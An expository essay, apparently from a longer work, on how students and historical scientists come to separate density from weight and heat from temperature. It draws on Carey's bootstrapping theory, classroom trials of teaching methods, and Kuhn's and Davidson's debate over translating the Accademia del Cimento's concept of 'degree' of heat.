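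Later studies found that children distinguish density from weight at an older age. According to TERC's *Conceptions of Treatment Students on the Grade 3 Pre-Interview*, a separate concept of density was "almost totally absent" among pupils starting third grade, at about eight. In *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change*, Smith, Snir and Grosslight (1992) found that most of their sixth and seventh graders did not consistently separate the two before they were taught the difference. The older children in the 1985 study all came from one private school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and their tasks needed no numbers, which may explain why they did so well.

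### A grain of rice and boxes of dots

Carol Smith, first author on the 1985 study, later designed lessons that help students through this change. Carey describes two of the exercises. The first uses a limiting case. The teacher asks students to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, half a grain, half of that, and so on. Most students agree that at some point the rice weighs 0 grams. The teacher then asks how a pile weighing 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing.

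A learner who thinks weight is what she feels in her hand can reasonably believe that a crumb of rice weighs nothing, but this belief makes density impossible to understand. Solid rice has a density of about 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre. If a thousandth of a cubic centimetre of it weighed nothing, that piece would have a density of zero, and rice would lose its density when someone cut it up. Density can belong to rice as a material only if every piece, however small, has some weight.

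The second exercise uses an analogy. Students look at a picture of boxes with dots in them. Three boxes with four dots each have 12 dots in all, and six such boxes have 24, but there are still four dots per box. The number of boxes and the total number of dots are extensive, and the number of dots per box is intensive. Students then match boxes to volume, dots to weight, and dots per box to density:

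D = W / V

Ten cubic centimetres of aluminium weigh 27 grams and 20 weigh 54, but the density is 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre in both cases.

In Carey's scheme, this formula can serve as a placeholder. A student can learn it by heart before she has an adult's concept of any of the three quantities. Carey's own example is a student who first meets the word "mass" in the sentence "force equals mass times acceleration". A student learning D = W/V may take W to mean how heavy a thing feels and V to mean how big it looks, and to her D is just the name for what she gets when she divides W by V. The rice and the dots then give her reasons to change what she means by W and V, and something familiar on which to model D.

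Smith, Maclin and colleagues (1997), in *Teaching for Understanding*, compared two ways of teaching a ten-week unit on matter, mass, volume and density. Thirty eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, were interviewed and took a written test before and after the unit. One group followed a standard course that emphasised formal definitions, measurement and calculation. In the other group's modified version, students stated and debated their own assumptions about matter, and used visual models and reasoning without numbers to work towards the formal definitions.

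Students on both courses gained a good quantitative understanding of mass, volume and density. Those on the modified course changed their qualitative ideas more and were better at connecting these ideas to their calculations. So students can learn to use the formula well without fully acquiring the concepts, and a test made up only of calculations would not show the difference.

The results of tests given before teaching support the rice exercise. Students who believed that every material object, however small or light, has weight were much more likely to have begun separating weight from density. Most students could also reason about proportions when the subject was sweetness, so their trouble with density was not simply trouble with ratios.

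Still, 30 students is a small number for comparing two courses, and the modified course differed from the standard one in several ways, so the debates might have helped more than the visual models. The trial shows that teaching qualitative ideas as well as formulas works better than concentrating on formulas, but not that students went through Carey's steps or that leaving one out would have stopped them.

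Ordinary schooling seems to do little to separate the two concepts. TERC's *Comparisons with the Control Students* reports that, in a later project with younger pupils, those who followed the usual curriculum made no significant progress in differentiating weight from density between the end of third grade and the end of fourth. By the end of fourth grade, pupils who had followed the project's curriculum were significantly ahead on many of the measures.

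*Bootstrapping Processes in the Development of Students' Commonsense Matter Theories* (Smith, 2007) looked more directly at how concepts change. Smith taught four eighth-grade classes a unit built on analogies, thought experiments and learning to measure, and assessed 42 students before and after it. Their ideas about matter, size and weight changed together, as expected if the concepts depend on one another. This gives some support to Carey's view, but Smith compared only two points in time, so the ideas may have changed one by one during the unit.

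### Where scientists get their placeholders

A child learns her number words, and a student her formula, from people who already understand them, but scientists making a discovery have no such teachers. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, says that they take their placeholders from work on another subject and guess that its structure will fit the new one. Her example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used the mathematics of forces in a fluid to model electricity and magnetism. He worked with diagrams because he found them easier to think with. The terms and equations of electromagnetic theory came out of this work, so he could not have started from them.

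Black's work on heat partly fits the scheme. He took the idea of a substance that passes between bodies without loss and matched it to thermometer readings. He also used a thought experiment, arguing that snowfields would melt within minutes if snow at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt. His "capacity for heat" is a good example of a placeholder, because at first it was only the number that made the heat lost by one body equal the heat gained by another.

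But some of Black's placeholders came from earlier writers. Boerhaave had already written of quantities of heat, and Martine had used the phrase for what his thermometers showed. Carey says that bootstrapping in the history of science never begins with learning a new set of symbols from other people. Black seems to be a mixed case, because he inherited a phrase, found that his predecessors had tied it to the wrong rule, and gave it a better use. The bootstrapping scheme is also loose enough that a historian could probably fit it to most discoveries in hindsight.

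Whether learners invent or inherit their placeholders matters for teaching. Black had to find out which analogy would work, and he could have spent years on a bad one. Smith already understood density, so she could choose boxes of dots knowing that the analogy would hold. Her students still had to change their concepts, but they didn't have to search for an analogy.

### Learning facts without changing concepts

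If conceptual change is a separate process from learning facts, some people might be good at learning facts and poor at changing their concepts. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, looked for this pattern in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability but leaves vocabulary relatively strong. One 21-year-old woman with the syndrome had read several novels about vampires. She explained that a vampire climbs into ladies' bedrooms at night and sinks his teeth into their necks. When the interviewer asked why, she thought for a long time and said that vampires "must have an inordinate fondness for necks".

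Johnson and Carey tested ten people with Williams syndrome, whose average age was 24 and who had the vocabulary of an average eleven-year-old. They compared the group with ten typically developing children who had similar vocabularies and were nearly ten on average, and with nine six-year-olds. Some tasks required only facts about animals. Others required concepts, such as life and death, that Carey believes children acquire through conceptual change after about the age of six.

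| Task | Williams syndrome | Matched children | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Bodily properties attributed to dogs, birds and worms | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Non-living things judged not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Understanding of death, from −1 to 2 | −0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Extended a new property from dogs to people | 20% | 70% | 11% |

The people with Williams syndrome knew as many facts about animals as the matched children, but they did much worse on the other tasks, at about the level of the six-year-olds or below. The contrast was clearest in the interviews about death. Half of those with Williams syndrome mentioned that the body decays and 70% mentioned heaven, compared with 40% of the matched children for each. Yet they described death as going away or as a kind of sleep, or did not explain what happens to the body's functions. None described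 it as the end of breathing, the heartbeat, or even moving and talking.

To guard against the possibility that the second group of tasks was just harder, Johnson and Carey used two nearly identical tasks with different content. They told participants that people have an organ called an omentum, and asked what else has one. Later they told them that dogs have something called a golgi, and asked the same question. Participants with Williams syndrome matched their controls on the first task but fell far behind in extending the property to people on the second. This is a good check but a limited one, because the six-year-olds also did well on the first task, which may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

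Someone who doubts that children's biological concepts change could also say that the second group of tasks requires people to connect facts, which people with Williams syndrome do poorly. That difficulty, rather than the lack of a concept that a six-year-old could not express, would explain their lack of insight into death. The study still shows that a person can know many facts about a subject without organising them as other adults do. It is only indirect evidence about heat, and Johnson and Carey do not claim to explain how conceptual change happens.

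### Whether the learner had the concept all along

Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends much of Fodor's argument, allows that bootstrapping may happen but denies that it produces anything new. He distinguishes possessing a concept from manifesting it. A person manifests a concept if she can use it in thought now, and possesses it if she could come to do so. In his view, bootstrapping may help a child manifest the concept of seven, but she must already have possessed it.

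Carey replies that this is true but uninformative. By Rey's definition, every newborn who will study physics already possesses the concept of a quark, and nobody would deny that a person who learns something was able to learn it. A theory of learning needs to explain how a learner becomes able to use the concept. Her reply seems right. Rey's distinction would be more useful if he could say what concepts and logic infants start with, and show that they are enough to build the rest.

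Carey disputes Fodor's first two premises by pointing to simpler kinds of learning. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn as nestlings which part of the sky is north by watching the point around which the stars turn. When an experimenter in a planetarium made the stars turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that one. They did not choose among hypotheses or build "north" out of other concepts. Similarly, a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept of that kind of animal without a definition.

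These examples refute the claim that all learning consists of testing hypotheses, but they don't explain how someone learns a concept like density. The bunting already has a use for north before it learns which direction that is, and the person who sees the kangaroo already has the concept of a kind of animal. Carey calls this the relatively easy route to new concepts. On the hard route, the learner has to build both the concept and the role it will play.

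Another philosopher, Daniel Weiskopf, argues that people can coin new mental symbols, and that this lets them think things they could not think before. Carey agrees that coining is part of every case, but replies that a new symbol also needs a meaning. Anyone told that a quark is a new kind of subatomic particle can coin a symbol for "quark", but someone who has never heard of subatomic particles cannot give it the same meaning as someone who knows about them. Carey's reply succeeds for cases like density, where students can have the word and the formula and still lack the concept. Weiskopf also doubts that placeholders have to be public words or symbols. Carey concedes that in principle they could be private mental symbols, but says she would need to see a plausible example.

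Rey has more specific objections to her account of counting. He argues that an analogy cannot create anything new, because the learner must already have both of the things she compares. Carey agrees that she must, but says that the child builds both during the earlier stages, when she memorises the list and works out the first few words. Rey also argues that a child who notices that three is one more than two must already understand that every number has a successor. Carey answers that the child needs only to compare very small groups. The idea that numbers go on for ever comes later. Both replies are convincing, because they point to abilities that experimenters have found in young children. (Lance Rips and Susan Hespos raise a related objection, that any route from old concepts to new ones would amount to a translation.)

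Rey's third objection, that any set of examples fits endlessly many rules, is harder to answer. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this. A child who knows "one" to "four" might conclude that the numbers start again after "six". Carey replies that every theory of learning has this problem, and that the child has few rules to choose from because she compares only two small structures in a familiar setting. This reasonably describes what limits the child, but it doesn't explain why she lines up those two structures rather than others. Without that explanation, Carey's theory can't predict which learners will succeed.

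Logicians can define the whole numbers using logic and a few basic ideas, and nobody knows how much logic infants have. Carey concedes that if infants have enough to define the numbers this way, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count gives children new expressive power, and say only that she had described how they come to use numbers.

Density raises the same difficulty. Anyone with an adult's concepts of weight and volume can define density as weight divided by volume, as Fodor's second premise allows. So density alone is not a counterexample to Fodor, and the argument against him depends on whether the child's concept of weight differs from an adult's. A defender of Fodor could say that a child who learns that a grain of rice weighs something has only corrected a false belief about very small things. Carey can reply that students revise their ideas of weight, size and matter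 together, as Smith found in 2007. This makes a change of concepts more likely, but people also revise connected beliefs together without changing their concepts.

Carey has therefore given a believable account of how a learner comes to use a concept she could not use before, but has not proved that the learner could not have expressed it by combining her original concepts in a way she had never tried. Teachers don't need that proof, because a student who has never thought of every crumb as having weight needs the same lesson whether or not she could in principle define density with the concepts she already has.

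## Teaching heat and temperature in the classroom

Measuring an object's temperature does not always change people's minds about how hot or cold it is. Lewis and Linn (1994), in *Heat, Energy and Temperature Concepts of Adolescents, Adults and Experts*, studied eighth-graders, adults without scientific training, and natural scientists. They gave the adults objects of different materials that were all at the same temperature, though some felt colder than others. Several of the adults trusted their hands over the thermometers, according to Haglund, Jeppsson and Schönborn (2015), in *Taking on the heat*. People in the study also said that metals attract or hold cold, and that wool warms things.

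The scientists' predictions were more accurate than the students', but Baser (2006), in *Effect of Conceptual Change Oriented Instruction on Students' Understanding of Heat*, notes that the scientists also had difficulty explaining everyday events. They may still have separated heat from temperature, since explaining why a metal spoon feels cold also requires some knowledge of conduction and skin. The adults' doubts about the thermometers matter more for teaching, because those doubts show that people can see an experiment give the right result and still not believe it.

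### The same experiments, taught in two ways

Baser's trial compared two classes that did the same experiments but discussed them differently. The 74 pupils, aged 12 or 13, went to a school in a Turkish city and had the same teacher. For about four weeks, both classes had two hours of ordinary lessons a week and two one-hour laboratory sessions. Baser randomly chose which class would have the new kind of laboratory session.

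Two classes did an experiment in which pupils put one hand in water at 0 °C and the other in water at 40 °C, then moved their hands to another bowl and described how it felt. The standard class, with 36 pupils, did the experiment and wrote a report. The other class, with 38, first discussed two children who wash their hands under the same tap on a winter day. One has been indoors and says the water is very cold. The other has just come in from outside and says it is lukewarm. The pupils argued about who was right, did the experiment, and then checked the water with a thermometer. They also touched the wooden and iron parts of their desks, guessed the temperatures and measured them. The teacher explained that they were feeling energy pass between the finger and the desk.

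Both classes took a multiple-choice test of 25 questions, none of which needed a calculation. The standard class got 54% of the answers right before the course and 64.2% afterwards, while the other class went from 52% to 78.4%.

At the start, 88% of all the pupils thought that heating always raises the temperature, the belief that Black refuted with melting ice. Four weeks later, 3 of the 38 pupils in the new class still thought so, compared with 12 of the 36 in the standard class. Fifteen pupils in the standard class still believed that temperature flows from a hot substance to a cold one. Half of that class thought aluminium foil would best keep a cola cold, while all but one of the pupils in the new class chose wool.

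Before the course, all but three of the 74 pupils knew that wool is good at keeping things hot. Baser reports that only 58.1% answered this question correctly afterwards. If that figure is correct, some pupils may have learned that wool keeps things cold and concluded that it could not also keep them hot.

The trial had only one class on each side, so other differences between the classes could explain part of the difference in results. The class taught by the new method also got extra measurements and a clearer explanation, so the argument at the start may not explain all of its advantage. Pupils' scores on a test of logical reasoning accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in results as the teaching method did. Still, both classes had felt the same bowls of water, so the trial is fairly good evidence that doing the experiment is not enough by itself.

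Christine Howe and her colleagues had studied which parts of such lessons matter. Haglund and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which children aged 8 to 12 worked in small groups on what makes hot water cool quickly. The children explained cooling best when they both compared containers that differed in only one respect and wrote down a rule. In a later study, Howe and Andrew Tolmie found that it was crucial for children to agree on a prediction and an explanation before testing. These studies were about cooling rather than the difference between heat and temperature, but they support Baser's decision to start with an argument.

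### Boiling water and liquid nitrogen

*Repairing Student Misconceptions in Heat Transfer Using Inquiry-Based Activities* (Prince, Vigeant and Nottis, 2016) describes a much larger trial with American engineering undergraduates, most of whom were taking a heat transfer course. The researchers designed eight activities of about 15 minutes each. Students wrote down what they expected to happen and why, did the experiment or ran a simulation, and wrote about what they had got wrong.

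In one activity, students add 100 grams of boiling water to one cup of liquid nitrogen and 500 grams of ice water to another, and weigh the cups to see which loses more nitrogen. Many think only about the temperature of the water and forget how much of it there is. Liquid nitrogen is at about −196 °C, so the water freezes in both cups. By the time it has become ice at 0 °C, the boiling water has given up

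100 × 4.19 × 100 + 100 × 334 ≈ 75,000 joules

The first term is the heat from cooling and the second is the latent heat of freezing. The ice water, if it contained no ice to begin with, has given up

500 × 334 = 167,000 joules

From then on, the larger mass of ice gives up five times as much heat as the smaller for every degree it cools. The boiling water evaporates nitrogen faster at first, but the ice water evaporates more in total. This is much like the problem of the iron nail and the tub of water, except that students can read the answer off a balance.

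A simulation compares two metal blocks at 100 °C with a single block of the same kind at 200 °C. The two blocks together melt as much ice as the single block, because they contain twice as much metal but are half as far above freezing. Prince and colleagues avoided real blocks because small differences between them might have seemed to confirm the students' mistakes. In a third activity, students cool two beakers of water with equal weights of ice, crushed in one beaker and squeezed into a snowball in the other. Many correctly expect the crushed ice to cool the water faster, but they also wrongly expect that water to end up colder.

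The researchers gave students 36 multiple-choice questions at the beginning and end of the semester. By the end, 344 students had taken the usual course and 497 had taken a course that included the activities. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Subject of the questions | Usual course, before | Usual course, after | With activities, before | With activities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
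| Temperature and energy | 53.6 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| Temperature and how hot things feel | 61.4 | 70.4 | 57.9 | 73.7 |
| Rate and amount of heat transfer | 36.8 | 42.6 | 33.5 | 64.4 |
| Radiation | 44.6 | 50.8 | 40.5 | 63.1 |
| All questions | 49.2 | 54.4 | 46.5 | 66.1 |

The questions on temperature and energy come closest to Black's distinction. A semester of the usual course raised scores on them by less than three points. The activities raised them by almost eleven, but this was the smallest gain of the four, and students still got more than a third of these questions wrong. They improved far more at distinguishing how fast heat moves from how much moves. The gain on temperature and energy may have been smaller partly because one of the two activities on that topic used gases expanding through a valve, which is a hard case even for engineers.

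Students were not assigned to the two kinds of course at random, so the lecturers who used the activities may simply have been better teachers. Nine of the 36 questions closely resembled the activities, but these can hardly explain the whole effect. The activities group gained about 14 points more than the other group across all the questions. The nine questions could account for that alone only if the group's extra gain on each of them was about 58 points. The improvement also lasted for some time, since students took the final test perhaps ten weeks after the first activities.

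### Showing both quantities at once

An experiment can show students that their answer was wrong without giving them a better way to think. In technical reports of 1986 and 1988, and in the chapter on the history of science, Wiser looked to computer models to help provide one, which can show the quantity of heat and the temperature in the same picture. In *Is heat hot?*, Wiser and Amin (2001) described energy as "summed over and distributed among molecules", a phrase quoted in *Improving Understanding of Heat and Temperature* (2018), a student's project on science teaching. The sum corresponds to the quantity of heat, and the average per molecule corresponds to the temperature.

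Suppose that a small block has 100 molecules with 6 units of energy each, and a large block of the same material has 1,000 molecules with 3 units each. The small block is hotter but has only 600 units in all, while the large one has 3,000. When the blocks touch, they settle at the same energy per molecule:

(600 + 3,000) ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 3.27 units

The small block has lost about 273 units of energy, and the large one has gained them. A student can see energy move from the block with less total energy to the block with more, because the direction depends on the energy per molecule. The picture serves roughly the same purpose for heat as the boxes of dots did for density in Smith's lessons.

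Because of latent heat, a model has to keep the energy of the molecules' motion separate from the rest of their energy. Otherwise, it would show ice getting warmer as it melts.

Wiser planned to compare two curricula for ninth-graders, according to the grant database Grantome. One used several interactive visual models, while the other, more standard curriculum had students derive laws from experiments and apply them to problems. Wiser expected students to separate heat from temperature in stages, and wanted to order the lessons to help them move from each stage to the next.

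Younger students may do better without a molecular model of heat. Linn and Muilenburg (1996), in *Creating lifelong science learners*, compared two groups of eighth-graders. One group was taught that heat flows from hotter to colder things, and the other was taught the more accurate theory of moving molecules. The heat-flow group learned more and were better at solving problems. They could easily test their model in the laboratory, which is hard to do with molecules. This suggests that the more accurate model isn't always the better one to start with, though the study didn't test Wiser's software, which could make the molecules' energy visible.

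Haglund and colleagues report that Arnold and Millar taught pupils to think of heat as something that warm objects store and that flows between them, much as supporters of the caloric theory had. In another class, of third- and fourth-graders, the teachers put up a poster saying that heat always flows from objects at a higher temperature to objects at a lower one. The children later went outside without their coats during a winter fire drill. Back in the classroom, one child said that normally "the coat traps all your body heat", and the children talked about how heat had passed from their bodies into the cold air.

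The sentence on the poster distinguishes heat, which flows, from temperature, which determines the direction of flow. A child could still take it to mean only that hot things warm cold things, which the Experimenters also believed. The remark about the coat is better evidence because it describes heat as something a body can keep or lose. But it does not mention temperature, so it cannot show that the child had separate concepts of the two.

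Haglund and colleagues gave infrared cameras to Swedish pupils aged 9 to 11. The pupils poured warm water into a mug and a thin plastic cup and watched to see which would get warmer. The researchers hoped the cameras would let students see heat moving on a screen, but the cameras show the temperature of each surface as a colour. The colours help pupils follow where things warm up, but melting ice would stay the same colour while taking in a great deal of heat. Pupils who call the colours "heat" could therefore continue to treat heat and temperature as a single concept.

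### Is heat hot?

Students may also misunderstand a lesson because they and the teacher use the same word for different things. Wiser's students use "heat" mainly to mean how hot something is, whereas physicists use it to mean energy, which is not itself hot or cold. If a teacher says that ice takes in heat as it melts, a student who hears "heat" as hotness will think that the ice is getting warmer.

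Wiser and Amin taught students about the concepts themselves as well as about heat, an approach they call metaconceptual teaching. Students consider that they and scientists may use the same term for different things, and that the scientific view can explain the everyday one. For example, physics can explain that metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because heat flows faster from the hand into metal. The student's experience of cold metal is real, but it does not measure temperature.

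Wiser and Amin report that connecting the everyday and scientific views of heat was successful in the classroom. They think this fits with the trouble young adolescents have in accepting two views as equally valid. If a teacher says only that "heat" has an everyday meaning and a scientific meaning, each fine in its place, students may also see no reason to use the scientific one outside physics lessons.

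Older students can have a different problem with the word "heat". Brookes and Etkina (2015), in *The Importance of Language in Students' Reasoning About Heat in Thermodynamic Processes*, interviewed ten university physics students. The students' definitions of "heat" were related to how they approached certain problems. Those who spoke of bodies or gases as containers of heat, with temperature measuring how much was inside, tended to treat heat as a state function, a quantity fixed by a system's present condition, whatever happened to it before. Heat is not a state function, because compressing a gas can leave it in the same condition as heating it over a flame.

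Talking about heat as a substance thus seems to help eighth-graders but mislead university students, probably because the two groups are given different problems. Treating heat as a substance gives the right answers when hot and cold water mix, as it did for Black, but the wrong ones for an engine or a compressed gas.

Brookes and Etkina's ten interviews cannot show whether the students' language caused their mistakes or merely reflected them. The study looked at how students talk, so it also doesn't show what happens when a teacher speaks of heat as a thing. It does suggest that thinking of heat as a substance isn't enough to separate it from temperature, since students who imagine a container of heat may still take the thermometer reading as the amount of heat inside.

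### Telling a concept from a formula

A student can put the numbers for a pan of water into Q = mcΔT and get the right number of joules without distinguishing heat from temperature. After four weeks of watching their teacher solve numerical problems on the board, a third of the students in Baser's standard class still thought that heating always raises the temperature.

Both Baser and Prince and colleagues therefore tested students with questions about concepts rather than calculations. Baser wrote the wrong answers to match mistakes that earlier researchers had found, so that a pupil's choice would show what she believed. (The printed questions are not perfect. One describes two iron balls and some wool, and then offers answers about blocks of wood.)

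Even a good question about whether heating always raises temperature may not reveal whether someone has separate concepts of heat and temperature. Boerhaave seems to have had both concepts, but he would probably have said that heating a body always raises its temperature. A pupil who gives up this belief has learned something important about melting, but her concepts of heat and temperature may not have changed.

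Average scores also don't show how many students have mastered the distinction between heat and temperature. If a class gets 63% of its answers right, most students may have mastered it while the rest have not, or every student may be getting about six questions in ten right by switching back and forth between the two ideas. Prince and colleagues' averages are consistent with either. To find out which is true, one would need to check whether each student uses amount and temperature in the right places throughout a set of related questions.

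Some students seem to go back and forth between ideas. In a 1996 study of 180 eighth-graders learning about heat, Eileen Lewis sorted them into "converging", "progressing" and "oscillating" learners. She found that the students' original ideas were hard to change, and that students gained more from activities that required sustained reflection. A single test could misrepresent an oscillating student's understanding, depending on when the student took it.

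Testing students again later can show whether what they learned has lasted. Clark and Jorde (2004), in *Helping students revise disruptive experientially supported ideas about thermodynamics*, added a model of how objects feel to a computer simulation of objects reaching the same temperature. Baser reports that students who used the added model did significantly better than the others, both on a test straight after the lessons and on a later one. Wiser and Amin wanted to go further and closely follow students' understanding as it changed. diSessa said he had looked for studies of this kind and not found any. Wiser's grant had included two, on how individual students came to separate heat from temperature with a computer model.

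Students also need questions that their lessons have not prepared them for. Quan (2011), in *Improvements of Student Understanding of Heat and Temperature*, examined a unit from *Physics by Inquiry*, a course in which students work out ideas from their own experiments. Students who had taken the course showed a solid understanding of the tasks it covered directly, but later research had found other difficulties that it did not address. Black's mixture of mercury and water would make a good question for such students. A student may be able to recite the formula and still say that the mercury must have lost more heat than the water gained because its temperature changed more. She is still treating temperature change as a measure of heat.

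## Translating a concept and learning it

A historian who reads the Experimenters has the reverse of the students' difficulty, because she already distinguishes heat from temperature and has to work out the reasoning of people who did not. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn recalls repeatedly finding passages that made no sense in old scientific texts, including those by Aristotle, Newton and Max Planck. Historians have often attributed such passages to error or superstition, sometimes correctly, but Kuhn thought that more often the historian had given a few words their modern sense. Aristotle's word for motion, for example, covered every change from one state to another, including changes in which nothing moves from place to place.

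Kuhn claims that once the historian knows how the author used those few words, she can usually understand the passage but may still be unable to translate it.

### What the words refer to

Much of the argument has been about phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists defined as the principle that burning bodies give off. Modern chemistry recognises no such thing, so by that definition the word refers to nothing. But the chemist Joseph Priestley also wrote of "dephlogisticated air" and described how to make it. Anyone who follows his description gets oxygen, or air with extra oxygen.

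The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained this by noting that people fix what a word refers to in several ways. They may define it, describe how to produce the thing, or point to familiar examples. The users of a theory assume that all these ways pick out the same thing. Judged by a later theory, some may pick out one thing, some another, and some nothing. Kitcher at first used this against Kuhn, because a historian who can say what Priestley was referring to each time he used a word seems to have translated him. By 1988 he accepted incommensurability, and *Incommensurability in cognitive guise* (Khalidi, 1998) quotes him as calling it "relatively commonplace in science".

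In Carey's account, Kuhn answers that a translation has to preserve more than what the words refer to. Priestley used one word because he thought all dephlogisticated substances shared a property that explained the rest of their behaviour. A modern translation might use "oxygen" in one sentence, "air enriched with oxygen" in the next and some other phrase in a third. Each sentence would be about the right substance, but the result would be what Kuhn called "a disjointed text", because a reader could not see why Priestley had put the sentences together.

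The translator's other option is to keep Priestley's word and explain it in a gloss before the text begins. Carey says that such a gloss changes the reader's language instead of translating into it. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn calls this work interpretation and holds that it is possible and essential, while translation is neither possible nor essential.

Kuhn used "translation" narrowly, to mean an almost mechanical replacement of old phrases with modern ones, following a manual that lists which substitutions keep true sentences true in each context. Professional translators do much more. Kuhn agreed that a person with enough imagination and effort can come to understand anything said in another language. But she does it by learning the language, and he thought someone could become bilingual and still be unable to translate one of her languages into the other.

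Translation fails, in his view, because people learn certain words together. A physics student, for example, learns "force" and "mass" together from Newton's second law and examples of its use, with almost no help from definitions. The chemists who wrote about phlogiston had learned the word along with "principle" and "element", which then had senses they have since lost. A translator who replaces one of these words has to explain it using the others.

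### Trying to translate the Experimenters

The Experimenters used a single thermal variable, which they called the "degree" of heat or of cold. A translator could translate "degree" as "temperature" throughout, as "quantity of heat" throughout, or as whichever seems to fit each case.

We can try this on a passage from the Academy del Cimento's experiments with salts. Its members mixed one part of sal ammoniac with two parts of oil of vitriol. The mixture smoked, frothed up to 25 times its bulk and looked as if it were boiling. Yet they reported "a strange degree of Cold produced therein, chilling the Glass that contained it", and said that the spirit in a thermometer quickly sank.

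If the word "temperature" is used throughout, the account becomes that the mixture reached a strangely low temperature, which chilled the glass and made the thermometer fall. The part about the thermometer is right, but how much the glass cools also depends on the amount of cold liquid. Ten grams of water at 0 °C will cool a one-kilogram glass jar from 20 °C by about one degree, while a kilogram of the same water will cool it by nearly 17.

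If the translator uses "quantity of heat" throughout, the mixture absorbed a strangely large quantity of heat, which cooled the glass. That explains the chilling, but the thermometer doesn't measure this quantity. Twice as much of the mixture would have absorbed twice as much heat and brought the spirit to about the same mark. This translation also replaces a cold that the mixture produced with heat that it absorbed. It therefore assumes that cold is not a real thing, a question the academy had left open.

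A translator who goes case by case can write that the mixture took heat from the glass and that its temperature fell a long way. This is good physics, but it relates two quantities in a way the Experimenters never did. In their sentence, a single thing appears in the mixture, chills the glass and pulls down the spirit.

The damage is worse in the passage on antiperistasis. The Experimenters plunged a vessel of powdered ice into boiling water, and the thermometer in the ice stayed at 13½ degrees. This was the mark for melting ice on the academy's 50-degree thermometer, according to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*. In the reverse experiment, they put a vessel of hot water into water mixed with ice, and the thermometer fell readily. They explained the difference by saying that liquid water "gave a passage to the Quality of the Ambient", meaning the heat or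 cold of the surroundings, more easily than ice did.

If the translator writes "temperature", the first half is true, since the temperature of the ice did not change. But in the second half, temperature passes through water more easily than through ice, and temperature doesn't pass through things. If she writes "quantity of heat", she has the Experimenters report that the ice gained no heat. This is false, because the ice was melting, which takes a great deal of heat.

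A translator going case by case would write that the temperature of the ice stayed the same because little heat got in. Each word is the best available, but the inference from a steady temperature to a lack of heat now depends on assuming that heat always raises the temperature of whatever it enters. The Experimenters did not state this assumption. They had only one concept and did not need it, because a thermometer that did not move showed that nothing had got through. The translator has given them two concepts and a false law connecting them, which makes their view similar to Boerhaave's.

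A short gloss could explain both passages. The Experimenters think that hot and cold bodies act on other bodies with more or less strength, and they call this strength a degree of heat or of cold. A stronger source heats or cools other bodies more, and faster. It also acts on the spirit in a thermometer, so the spirit's movement shows how strong the source is. A reader who has learned this doesn't need to translate the word "degree". She will see why the same cold chilled the glass and lowered the spirit, and why the Experimenters took the steady thermometer as a sign that the ice was keeping out the boiling water's heat.

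The gloss follows Wiser and Carey's interpretation, which two passages can't prove. Waller's English also has "Cold" and "Quality" where a single term would make the argument neater. The passages show what a translation would lose if the Experimenters did have a single concept.

### Why the failure runs both ways

Black's discovery that ice takes in heat as it melts, with no change of temperature, cannot be translated into the Experimenters' language either. In their terms, melting ice would gain in degree of heat while its degree of heat stayed the same, which is a contradiction. The Experimenters could have learned to state the discovery, as Black's students did, but only by learning his terms first.

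Carey points out that the Florentine theory, unlike the phlogiston theory, has no words for things that do not exist, so such words cannot explain why translation fails here. Everything the Experimenters wrote about can still be studied, and the trouble comes entirely from how they connected their main concepts.

A physicist might try to get around this by adding "degree of heat" to her own vocabulary. Kuhn allowed that people can add such terms to a language, but only if they keep them apart and reserve them for a special purpose. If the physicist calculated with degrees of heat, she would have to add them in some problems and average them in others. She can explain the term and use it to report what the Experimenters said, but she can't use it in her own physics.

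She can still say where the Experimenters went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* notes that Kuhn repeatedly insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. Most of the words in the ice experiment, such as "ice", "boiling water" and "thermometer", mean the same to both sides. Both could have agreed to pour off the water and weigh it, and the Experimenters would then have had to explain why so much ice had melted if the heat had not got in.

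The later theory can also explain why the earlier one worked in some cases and failed in others, which the earlier theory cannot do for the later one. A physicist can go through the *Saggi* and say, for each use of "degree", whether it refers to temperature, heat or a mixture of the two. She can then explain why the comparison of salts worked, since the Experimenters had kept the amounts equal, and why the explanation of the ice did not. Her criticism is that no single quantity fits all the ways they used their concept, and she can make this judgment about the concept without translating their sentences.

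### Davidson's objection

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking is incoherent. Kuhn describes the ideas of earlier scientists well in modern English, so modern English must be able to express them. If we could translate nothing that a group of people said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. To interpret people, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things.

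This is a strong argument against the claim that two groups might share no concepts. It is much weaker against local incommensurability, because a historian can then use the large shared vocabulary to work out what the Experimenters meant by a degree of cold. Kuhn would add that she has learned their language, and that she can describe a concept in English without having an English phrase that can replace it.

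But the gloss is in English too, which gives Davidson's side a better argument. If a few English sentences are enough to explain "degree of heat", they should count as its translation. Edward makes a version of this argument against Carey in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*. Carey rejects the gloss as a translation because it teaches language, and a case-by-case version because it is disjointed. Edward doubts that any one idea of translation rules out both. If translating means expressing the same propositions with the concepts we have, a disjointed version can still be a translation. If it means getting two rivals to understand each other, the gloss succeeds. Edward admits that Carey might still find an idea of translation that rules out both.

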